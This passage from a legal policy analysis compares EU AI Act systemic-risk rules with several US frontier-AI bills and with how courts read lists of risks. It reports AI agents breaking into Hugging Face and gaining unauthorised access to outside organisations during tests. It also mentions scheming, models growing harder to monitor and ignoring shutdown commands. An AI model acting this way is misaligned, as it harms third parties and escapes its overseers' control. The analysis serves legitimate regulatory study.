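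That impact can come from the models' "reach" or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to any of five interests: fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety and "society as a whole". These interests are much broader than those in the FRONTIER Act. If a criminal used a model to publish a million patients' medical records, a European lawyer could show harm to a protected interest by citing the right to data protection, without putting a price on the leak. Harm to "society as a whole" could include a loss of public trust in elections, or perhaps mass unemployment. The harm does not have to be imminent, because a reasonably foreseeable effect is enough.

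Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it and then to their customers. This phrase describes a defect that spreads from one model into thousands of apps more naturally than it describes a lone terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a nerve agent. The Commission would presumably answer that the dangerous capability spreads too, because every app built on the model could offer the same help.

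### Which models the rules cover

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls under the systemic-risk rules if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American figure. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise during training. If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model.

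A developer can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Hacker and colleagues go further and argue that high-impact capabilities alone can't be enough, because a frontier model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk. Their argument is sensible but hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 51, which requires only one of its two conditions.

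When the Commission designates a model, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing power used and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions autonomy, access to tools, and the number of business and end users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

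A popular but less capable model could therefore come under the rules. It's unclear what its developer would have to do, since the risks it must assess are still those "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The Commission can change the 10^25 compute figure and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*, it can update the criteria in Annex XIII in the same way. Under Recital 111, the compute figure should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can therefore adjust which models the rules cover, but only the legislature can change the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

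### The four risks in the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, requires developers of the covered models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these requirements.

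The Code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four "specified systemic risks": help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, such as using personalised deception to change what large numbers of people believe or do. The American definitions include rough counterparts of the first three but not of harmful manipulation, which covers election interference that would never meet a casualty threshold.

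Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a company compiles a list of risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It then considers the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. An appendix gives six characteristics that suggest a risk is systemic: it grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops fast, compounds, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm.

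Suppose a model gives slightly worse career advice to people with foreign-sounding names. The harm grows with the number of users and compounds over a career, but it develops slowly and may be no greater than with older models. A company could honestly decide that this is or isn't a systemic risk, but it must assess the risk from biological weapons regardless.

The first draft of the compulsory list, of November 2024, had six risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The third draft, of March 2025, had the same four as the final Code and let companies choose whether to consider risks to fundamental rights. The final version is somewhat stricter, because signatories must at least include those risks when they identify risks. Hacker and colleagues describe the result as a compromise between participants who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers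 and others who wanted equal attention to harms to rights. Equal attention would have made companies' costs harder to predict.

The Code is voluntary. Article 55 presumes conformity with the Act only for companies that comply with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write, although Hacker and colleagues write that companies following the Code also benefit from this presumption. Until such a standard exists, a signatory may rely on the Code "to demonstrate compliance". Following it is therefore good evidence of compliance but probably not conclusive. A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

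### From a concern to a restriction

The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its powers range from less to more intrusive, but the Act does not require it to use the less intrusive ones first.

| Power | What must be shown | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | That it needs the information to assess compliance | Demand documents and answers |
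| Evaluation (Article 92) | That the information is insufficient, or that it is investigating systemic risks | Test the model, with access to source code |
| Mitigation request (Article 93) | A "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | Ask for safeguards |
| Market restriction (Article 93) | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Ask the developer to limit, withdraw or recall the model |

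Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, before it evaluates a model. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists is one reason to start an evaluation. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and any request for access to the model must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request mitigation measures if an evaluation has led to a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Act defines neither "serious" nor "substantiated". "Substantiated" presumably means that the evaluation must produce evidence, but a "concern" is a lower standard than a finding that harm is likely, and much lower than the imminent risk that the FRONTIER Act would require.

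Oddly, that standard appears only in the clause on mitigation. The next clause lets the Commission ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", with no condition beyond the article's opening words, "where necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires an evaluation and a substantiated concern before the Commission can ask for a mitigation such as a filter, but not before it asks for a recall. The drafters may have wanted a recall to be available also when a developer simply disobeys, for example by refusing to assess its model. A recital that Springlex reproduces supports this explanation, since it lists market restrictions among the ways to enforce the Act's obligations. Still, proportionality probably prevents the Commission from requesting the harshest measure on the least evidence.

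The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer commits to reducing the risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the case. Anthropic's June restrictions also ended with promises from the company.

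Article 93 sets no end date for restrictions, whereas a final order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 90 days without a new finding. The recital does give developers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, including written reasons and, except in urgent cases, at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts.

The power to restrict also applies only to models on the market. The Commission can't use it to stop a company from running a model internally, or to make a company offer Europeans a model that it has withheld, such as Mythos.

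### How proportionality limits the power

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, and it binds the Commission whether or not a particular article mentions it. A restriction must be suited to its aim, go no further than needed, and impose burdens that do not outweigh the protection it provides.

Suppose an evaluation shows that criminals could use the model that finds flaws in hospital software to attack European power grids, and the Commission asks the developer to withdraw it. The developer might reply that withdrawal wouldn't work, because criminals could use the model from outside the EU or might already have its weights. It might propose a milder measure, such as identity checks or a filter that blocks exploit code. It could also argue that hospitals would lose more protection than grid operators would gain. The Commission would need a good answer to each argument.

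Proportionality therefore requires the European test to consider the benefits of access, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary decide whether to consider them when suspending a model. Proportionality also provides a second basis for arguments about marginal risk. If other models on the market give the same help, withdrawing one model may protect so few people that the measure is unsuited to its aim.

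EU legislators use the same reasoning when they write bans. In July 2026, they amended the AI Act to prohibit systems that generate realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the amending law, calls the ban proportionate in its preamble because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. The preamble adds that providers of systems not intended for such images need only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

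That ban targets a specific harm, so it is fairly easy to check whether it goes too far. An official weighing a poorly understood risk to "society as a whole" has much less to measure. Proportionality would require that official to consider a filter before a recall, but it doesn't determine how large the risk must be to justify acting at all.

### The first cases

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and by early December it had publicly used only the mildest, the power to request information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the Commission had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly received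 them after the AI Office decided that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

In the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

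The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that a model does not count as a general-purpose AI model while its developer uses it only for research, development or prototyping before release. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over the incidents because they happened during tests.

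The Commission's best reply is probably Article 55, which requires developers to address risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. A recital quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) also preserves a developer's duties once the model reaches the market. The Commission could argue that the risk assessment for a released model should have covered how the company tested it. Officials may be considering this argument, since Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

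The exemption for work before release is hard to apply to a model already on sale in Europe. The developer has a stronger case if the agents ran on a model it had never released. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, if the use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. An attack on European computers might affect those rights, but the drafters were probably thinking of ordinary business use, not an escape from a test.

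OpenAI's duties under the Act already applied when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, though the company could also object that the Commission could not yet impose fines. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the attack but that the reporting duty may not cover future incidents.

Several civil society groups want the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market. Removal seems a poor response when a model escapes from a test, because it would take the model from customers and leave the test environment unchanged. A mitigation request could address the test environment directly. The groups are more persuasive when, according to Uuk, they call for the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, since the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations.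 Without that capacity, officials would struggle to substantiate a concern about any model.

### Is the definition too narrow?

Hacker and colleagues think the Act makes a basic mistake by tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. They point out that older and smaller models, such as image generators that "undress" people in photographs, have already caused severe harm. The link also means that when better models overtake an older one, a risk it poses may stop being "specific" to frontier capabilities, even if just as many people still use it in the same way.

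In practice, the rules' coverage changes more slowly than this suggests. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations stays above the threshold until the Commission raises it, whatever competitors release. But the threshold only determines which models the rules cover, so the developer of an ageing model could still argue that the model's risks no longer exceed those of less capable models and therefore aren't systemic.

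The definition can produce odd results for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Hacker and colleagues cite research that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the decline matters because a risk that falls as models improve is hard to call specific to the best ones, as the definition requires. Hallucinations might still do more damage in better models if people find them more convincing, and Hacker and colleagues see this as the only basis, and a narrow one, for including them.

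Their second complaint is about the Code. Signatories must consider fundamental rights, among other interests, when identifying systemic risks, but none of the four specified risks is mainly about rights. The critics doubt that companies and the AI Office will give much attention to discrimination when the Code concentrates on those four. That is plausible, since each company judges for itself whether a risk outside the list is systemic, and deciding that it is means more work.

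They propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the rule on which developers have duties. The EU could still limit the duties to large models or large companies for practical reasons, without implying that only those models are dangerous. This seems right, because small developers would stay outside the rules, but a frontier developer could no longer ignore a serious harm just because weaker models cause it too. They would also drop the market condition, which excludes few risks that anyone would want left out.

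### The Digital Services Act

The EU already had a broader list of systemic risks in its Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the spread of illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights; effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and harms involving gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being. The DSA gives no general definition of systemic risk, and the list isn't exhaustive.

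Hacker and colleagues prefer this approach, because it has no market condition and doesn't depend on a platform being technically advanced. Applying each text to three contested harms, they reach these results:

| Harm | AI Act's definition | Code's four specified risks | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Included, though the evidence on advanced models is mixed | Not included | Included |
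| Hallucinations | Doubtful | Not included | Included when they affect elections or personality rights |
| Environmental damage | Included, because advanced models use far more resources | Not included | Arguably included |

But the DSA covers these harms only on very large services, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that isn't part of one. The two laws also overlap when a company builds a model into its own social network or search engine. Under the July 2026 amendments, the platform's DSA risk assessment is then the "first point of entry" for examining the AI system, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

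### The case for a short list

A company can design experiments for the four specified risks, such as testing whether a model helps biologists plan a dangerous procedure or breaks into a copy of a corporate network. No comparable test exists for harm to "society as a whole", and a company told to test for everything might produce a long report and learn little. A short list also makes costs more predictable and lets a regulator with few technical staff concentrate on the worst dangers. Hacker and colleagues accept such reasons for limiting which developers have duties, but not for narrowing the concept of systemic risk.

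Other European rules cover part of what the list omits. An employer that uses a biased model to choose staff must comply with equality law, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. These rules leave gaps, because many ordinary chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act. Legislators can fill a gap with a specific rule, as they did with the July ban on sexual images, but in that case they acted only after the abuse had become widespread.

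Supporters can also argue that discrimination is easier to correct than the release of a pathogen, because officials can measure it and order changes. Hacker and colleagues answer that a later update to the model does not undo years of exclusion from jobs or credit. They are right about the people already harmed, but an update would still protect later applicants, and nothing similar is possible once a pathogen has spread.

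These arguments justify a short list of compulsory tests, but they don't make the Commission's power predictable, because Article 93 refers to systemic risk in general rather than to the Code's four risks. Even if a developer passed every specified test, the Commission could still ask it to withdraw its model because of discrimination. The developer could dispute whether the risk was systemic and whether withdrawal was proportionate, but it could not object that discrimination was missing from the list.

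## Closed, open and amendable lists of risks

The EU's Code of Practice lists four risks for companies to assess, but the list doesn't limit the Commission's power to restrict a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a short list of similar dangers, but the clauses around it would make the list a limit on the Commerce Secretary's power. A model that endangered thousands of people in a way not on that list could not pose a "catastrophic risk" under the bill.

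### What a list can do

Suppose a statute lists three dangers: biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A company then builds a model that imitates bank officials so convincingly that fraudsters could use it to start bank runs. Whether an official can suspend the model depends on how the statute uses the list. The clauses below are invented.

| Use of the list | Model clause | Result for the bank-run model |
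|---|---|---|
| Only gateway to a power | "The Secretary may suspend a model only if it creates a serious risk of a biological attack, a cyberattack or loss of control." | The Secretary can't suspend it |
| Rebuttable presumption | "The Secretary must presume that a model capable of a biological attack, a cyberattack or escaping control endangers the public, unless the evidence shows otherwise." | The Secretary must prove the danger without the presumption's help |
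| Illustration of a general phrase | "The Secretary may suspend a model that seriously endangers the public, for example by enabling a biological attack, a cyberattack or loss of control." | The Secretary can suspend it if the danger is serious enough |
| Minimum for assessment | "A developer must assess at least the risks of a biological attack, a cyberattack and loss of control." | The developer may ignore bank runs, and the clause gives nobody a power to suspend |

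Under the FRONTIER Act, a restriction must be based on a listed risk, which gives developers the most certainty. The Code of Practice lists the minimum set of risks that companies must test for. That list can still affect restrictions indirectly, because officials will usually have the best evidence about the risks on it.

With a presumption, officials don't have to prove repeatedly that help with a biological attack is dangerous. It also leaves room for exceptions, such as a model that can plan an attack but reliably refuses to. Drafters have to decide how much evidence rebuts the presumption. If any doubt is enough, the presumption achieves little, and if the Secretary must be certain that the model is safe, it works almost like a ban.

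### How courts read lists

Judges in the United States and Britain have long used the rule of thumb that naming some things in a list can exclude others (*expressio unius*). Under this rule, a statute that lets an official suspend a model for three named reasons presumably doesn't allow a fourth.

The rule is weaker when the wording suggests that the list only gives examples. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), an oil company refused to employ a man at a refinery because the work might damage his liver. Under disability law, an employer's standards "may include" a requirement that workers not endanger other people in the workplace. He argued that by naming danger to others, Congress had ruled out requirements based on danger to the worker himself. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, partly because "may include" introduced an example.

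Under the other rule, judges read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it (*ejusdem generis*, "of the same kind"). A 1919 statute made it a federal crime to take a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines. It defined the term with a list of automobiles, trucks and motorcycles that ended in "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". William McBoyle moved a stolen aeroplane across state lines. An aeroplane propels itself and doesn't run on rails, but in 1931 the Supreme Court held that the statute covered only vehicles that run on land, like the ones it named. Congress added aircraft in 1945.

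Neither rule is absolute. In 2008, the Court held 5–4 that "any other law enforcement officer" covered prison guards, even though the phrase followed a mention of customs and excise officers. The majority took "any" at face value.

Small changes in wording can therefore change which models a law covers. Suppose a statute lets the Secretary suspend a model that poses a "serious risk", and defines that term. If "serious risk" *means* a risk of a biological attack, a cyberattack or loss of control, the definition excludes the bank-run model. If "serious risk" *includes* those three, the term probably also keeps its ordinary meaning, which most people would take to cover a wave of bank failures.

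Adding "or any other risk" to the end of the closed version has a less certain result. Read literally, those words would cover a model that gives bad restaurant advice, so a judge would look for what the three named dangers have in common. The government might say that each can cause sudden, large-scale harm, as a bank run can. The developer might say that each involves a weapon, broken computer security or a machine out of control, whereas a bank run works by deceiving people. Either reading is plausible. A drafter could settle this by naming the common feature, for example "any other risk of sudden and severe harm to at least 1,000 people". Writing "any other risk, whether or not similar to those listed" would also settle it, but the list would then have almost no effect and the Secretary would have an open-ended ground.

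### Six kinds of incident in the AI Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in government testing. The tests would measure the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines with six items:

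- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government will weaponise the system
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming, meaning that a system deceives the people who design or operate it
- an attempt to bring about any of the above

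The list is formally closed, because the bill says what the term "means" and has no catch-all item at the end. But several items are so broad that this hardly matters, and a closed list of such items can easily cover more than an open list of narrow ones. The bank-run model, for example, would probably count as a threat to critical infrastructure, because the bill borrows a definition from an older statute that covers systems vital to national economic security.

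The fourth item covers harms that casualty thresholds leave out. Read literally, though, its "and" requires an incident to erode civil liberties, competition and labour markets all at once. A police force's use of a model to track protesters might fall outside the item because it did no harm to competition or jobs. The sponsors surely didn't intend this, and a court might read "and" as "or", but replacing "and" with "or" in the text would remove the doubt.

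Loss of control has its own list of seven behaviours. The first is behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming", which includes a chatbot writing 300 words when someone asks for 200. The last covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The harm condition is more naturally read as applying only to this last item, although a developer could argue that "otherwise" shows the first six behaviours must be harmful to humanity too, which would be a sensible limit.

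In this bill, the list mostly determines what the government tests for. A list this wide would be alarming if it set the grounds for suspending models. The bill bans a developer from deploying a covered model, even a harmless one, unless the developer takes part in the programme and hands over what the Secretary of Energy requests, which can include the model's code, training data and weights. The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day. The ban doesn't depend on test results, so a developer that met both conditions could still release a model that did terribly in the tests.

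The bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals". The tests might still delay a release, because the bill doesn't say whether a developer has "participated" before the department has finished testing. The same article quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who wants reports of adverse events after release as well as tests before it. The bill defines an adverse incident at length but requires a developer to report one only if the Secretary asks.

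### "Precursor" traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It has not become law. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or any system that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. Developers would also have to stop work on models trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such models.

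A separate ban applies to systems that are not yet superintelligent. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

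The general phrase "could lead to" superintelligence could matter as much as the list of traits. A model that bluffs at poker deceives humans, but it's hard to see how bluffing could lead to superintelligence, so its developer has broken the law only if having a listed trait is enough by itself. Reason objects to the list itself. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. By the sponsors' own account, the leading companies' current models already have two of the banned traits.

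The libertarian magazine Reason opposes the bill, but this part of its argument is strong. It cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. A lawyer might dispute whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The best defence is that the bill refers to "the process" of research, so a model that does many research tasks but still needs people to choose the projects hasn't automated it. That argument will get harder to make as models do more of the work.

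Supporters might answer that the bill is meant to catch today's models. Casar wrote "Ban RSI" in November, referring to recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI), and a ban that waited for complete automation could come too late. But Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The model that finds flaws in hospital software might well have the hacking trait, so a hospital that ran its own copy could be breaking the law by possessing it. If most advanced models have at least one precursor trait, the new department would also have few left to approve under the charter scheme.

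An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, suggests a partial solution. The agency would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as ignoring shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Removing a tendency to ignore shutdown commands would affect legitimate users very little, but removing the ability to break into computers might also remove what makes the model useful for defence.

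The bill's breadth is more serious because its penalties run to 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). According to Reason, they cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who suspected that a model could speed up research, and kept working on it, might count as reckless. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

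The 2025 bill also defines superintelligence, but a system must have all three listed characteristics: long autonomous operation in pursuit of broad objectives, human-level ability or better across most domains, and the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Under the 2026 bill, a capacity for self-modification alone could make a system illegal, with no need to show that it threatens human control.

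Adding a trait to a list makes it cover more models if any one trait is enough, and fewer if all are required. Suppose each trait appears in one model in five, independently of the others. Then about 74% of models have at least one of six traits (1 − 0.8⁶), while 0.8% have all of three (0.2³). Real traits tend to occur together in the most capable models, so the actual gap would be smaller, but in the same direction.

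A presumption would suit the precursor traits better than an outright ban. The department could presume that a model able to automate AI research was too dangerous to release, and the developer could try to show that its safeguards were adequate. Officials would still have a warning before superintelligence arrived, and hospitals would have a way to keep the flaw-finding model. But the department would need enough technical skill to tell good evidence from bad.

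### Who may change a definition

Congress took 14 years to add aircraft to the stolen-vehicle statute. AI changes faster than that, so most drafters let someone update at least part of the law. They have usually allowed changes to the coverage threshold but not to the list of dangers.

Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Like a statute, a joint resolution has to pass both houses and go to the president. The Secretary could therefore do little more than make formal suggestions, which Congress could ignore. Most federal regulations, by contrast, take effect unless Congress passes a resolution to stop them.

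California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. The threshold could have gone up or down without a vote in the legislature, but the definition of "critical harm" would have stayed as the legislature wrote it.

The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act), a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, lets the Under Secretary for AI Security raise but not lower its thresholds for training compute, revenue and AI spending. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion with reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

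This protects small developers from an agency that wants to expand its reach. But it conflicts with the bill's instruction that the Under Secretary set thresholds covering the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, considering advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms usually let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 after four years. An Under Secretary who saw dangerous models appearing at that level could not lower the threshold to cover them.

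Two laws outside AI let officials change the list of risks. Britain's Enterprise Act lets ministers add grounds for intervening in company mergers, and a US bioterrorism statute lets agencies decide which germs and toxins need special controls.

| Text | Status | What can change | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill | Models covered | The Energy Secretary proposes, Congress must approve |
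| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Models covered | A state agency, every year |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, upward only | The Under Secretary, after a review at least every two years |
| Enterprise Act 2002 | UK law | Grounds for intervention | Ministers, with Parliament's approval |
| Pathogen and toxin list | US law | The list of dangers | Federal agencies, after a review at least every two years |

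### Merger grounds in Britain

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, an independent authority normally decides whether a merger may go ahead, and it considers only competition. A minister can intervene on other grounds only if section 58 of the Act specifies them. The original ground was national security, and Parliament soon added several about newspapers and broadcasting. Ministers can add others by order if both Houses approve.

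British ministers added financial stability to the list during the financial crisis of 2008. Lloyds TSB wanted to take over HBOS, a large bank close to collapse, and competition officials were likely to object. The Enterprise Act 2002 lets a minister intervene in a merger on an unlisted ground, provided that the minister then seeks Parliament's approval to add it. If the ground isn't added within 24 weeks, it can no longer be considered in the case.

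The Business Secretary intervened on September 18, and the order adding "the stability of the UK financial system" took effect about five weeks later, on October 24. Most statutes take far longer. A week after the order took effect, the minister cleared the merger, even though the competition authority had found that it could substantially reduce competition. That decision is open to question, because HBOS's losses turned out to be so large that the government had to rescue the combined bank and ended up with more than 40% of it.

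In June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers added the country's capability to deal with public health emergencies to the list. They worried that buyers might take over important medical suppliers while share prices were low. In both cases the list omitted a serious danger until a crisis exposed the gap, and the government filled it within months.

Other gaps remained because governments chose to leave them. When the American company Kraft bought the chocolate maker Cadbury in 2010, many people wanted ministers to protect British jobs. Kraft had said it expected to keep a factory near Bristol open, but within days of winning control it confirmed that the factory would close. Employment wasn't a ground for intervention, and the government didn't propose adding it. Four years later, when Pfizer tried to buy AstraZeneca, some politicians wanted a ground to protect scientific research,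 but Pfizer gave up before the government acted. Because the law listed the grounds, people could see that ministers had made these choices, even if they disagreed with them. An official who can cite "the public interest" without a list never has to decide openly whether jobs or research count.

A similar power could work for AI. If the bank-run model appeared under a statute that named only biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, the Secretary could suspend it at once on the new ground of financial stability. The suspension would end unless Congress approved the ground within a fixed time. Approval would be harder to get in the United States than in Britain, because a British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, while a president often faces a Congress controlled by the other party. American drafters would have to allow more time or accept that some justified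 suspensions would lapse.

### The US list of dangerous pathogens and toxins

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 requires the Department of Health and Human Services to list biological agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. Laboratories that want to hold a listed agent, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, must register with the government, and their staff must pass a security check. The Department of Agriculture keeps a similar list for threats to animals and plants.

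Congress set criteria for the list and let the agencies decide which agents to include. Officials must consider an agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, whether effective drugs and vaccines exist, and any other criteria they find appropriate. They must review the list at least every two years, and they can remove agents as well as add them. In 2012, for example, they removed the fungus that causes valley fever, which made it easier to study.

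Officials have added some dangers to the list much faster than others. In 2005, government scientists and their colleagues reported that they had reconstructed the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, and officials listed it the same month. The SARS virus killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, but officials didn't list it until 2012. In November 2021, they added laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses with immediate effect and took public comments afterwards. A duty to review a list every two years doesn't guarantee that officials will add an obvious danger promptly.

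Naming organisms also misses dangers that come from a technique. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported that they had built the horsepox virus from pieces of mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Horsepox is not on the American list, but critics pointed out that much the same method might recreate its relative smallpox, which is. In 2010, a committee of the US National Research Council had considered whether the government could define dangerous agents by what their genes would do. It concluded that nobody could yet predict this reliably from a DNA sequence, so regulators kept using names.

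Drafters of AI laws have mostly listed capabilities instead of naming individual models. A statute that named models would be out of date within weeks, and developers could avoid it by changing a model slightly. But a company can't tell whether its model "could lead to" superintelligence as easily as a laboratory can usually identify anthrax with a genetic test. A statute could combine the two approaches by listing the dangerous capabilities and letting an agency publish, and regularly revise, the tests that show whether a model has them. Developers would then know what to measure before release, and the agency could update outdated tests without expanding its own power.

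## When companies withhold models: the public interest in competition law

A company that withholds a powerful model from the public usually doesn't have to show that a particular danger justifies the decision. Competition law comes closest to reviewing its reasons, because it limits what a dominant company may refuse to sell and what rivals may agree among themselves. A bill before the US Senate would excuse rivals that jointly delay a model over one of six listed security risks.

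### Who could use Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers got similar tools, and said that a wider release would need better safeguards.

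Eleven outside organisations became launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

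The first group included only one bank, according to The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). Michael Theurer of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, said that German banks could not test which of their weaknesses the model would find without access to it. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank confirmed in May that no euro area bank had access, according to its *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026). He called the model a "game-changer" and told banks to treat minor flaws as urgent, because Mythos could quickly combine several into a serious attack.

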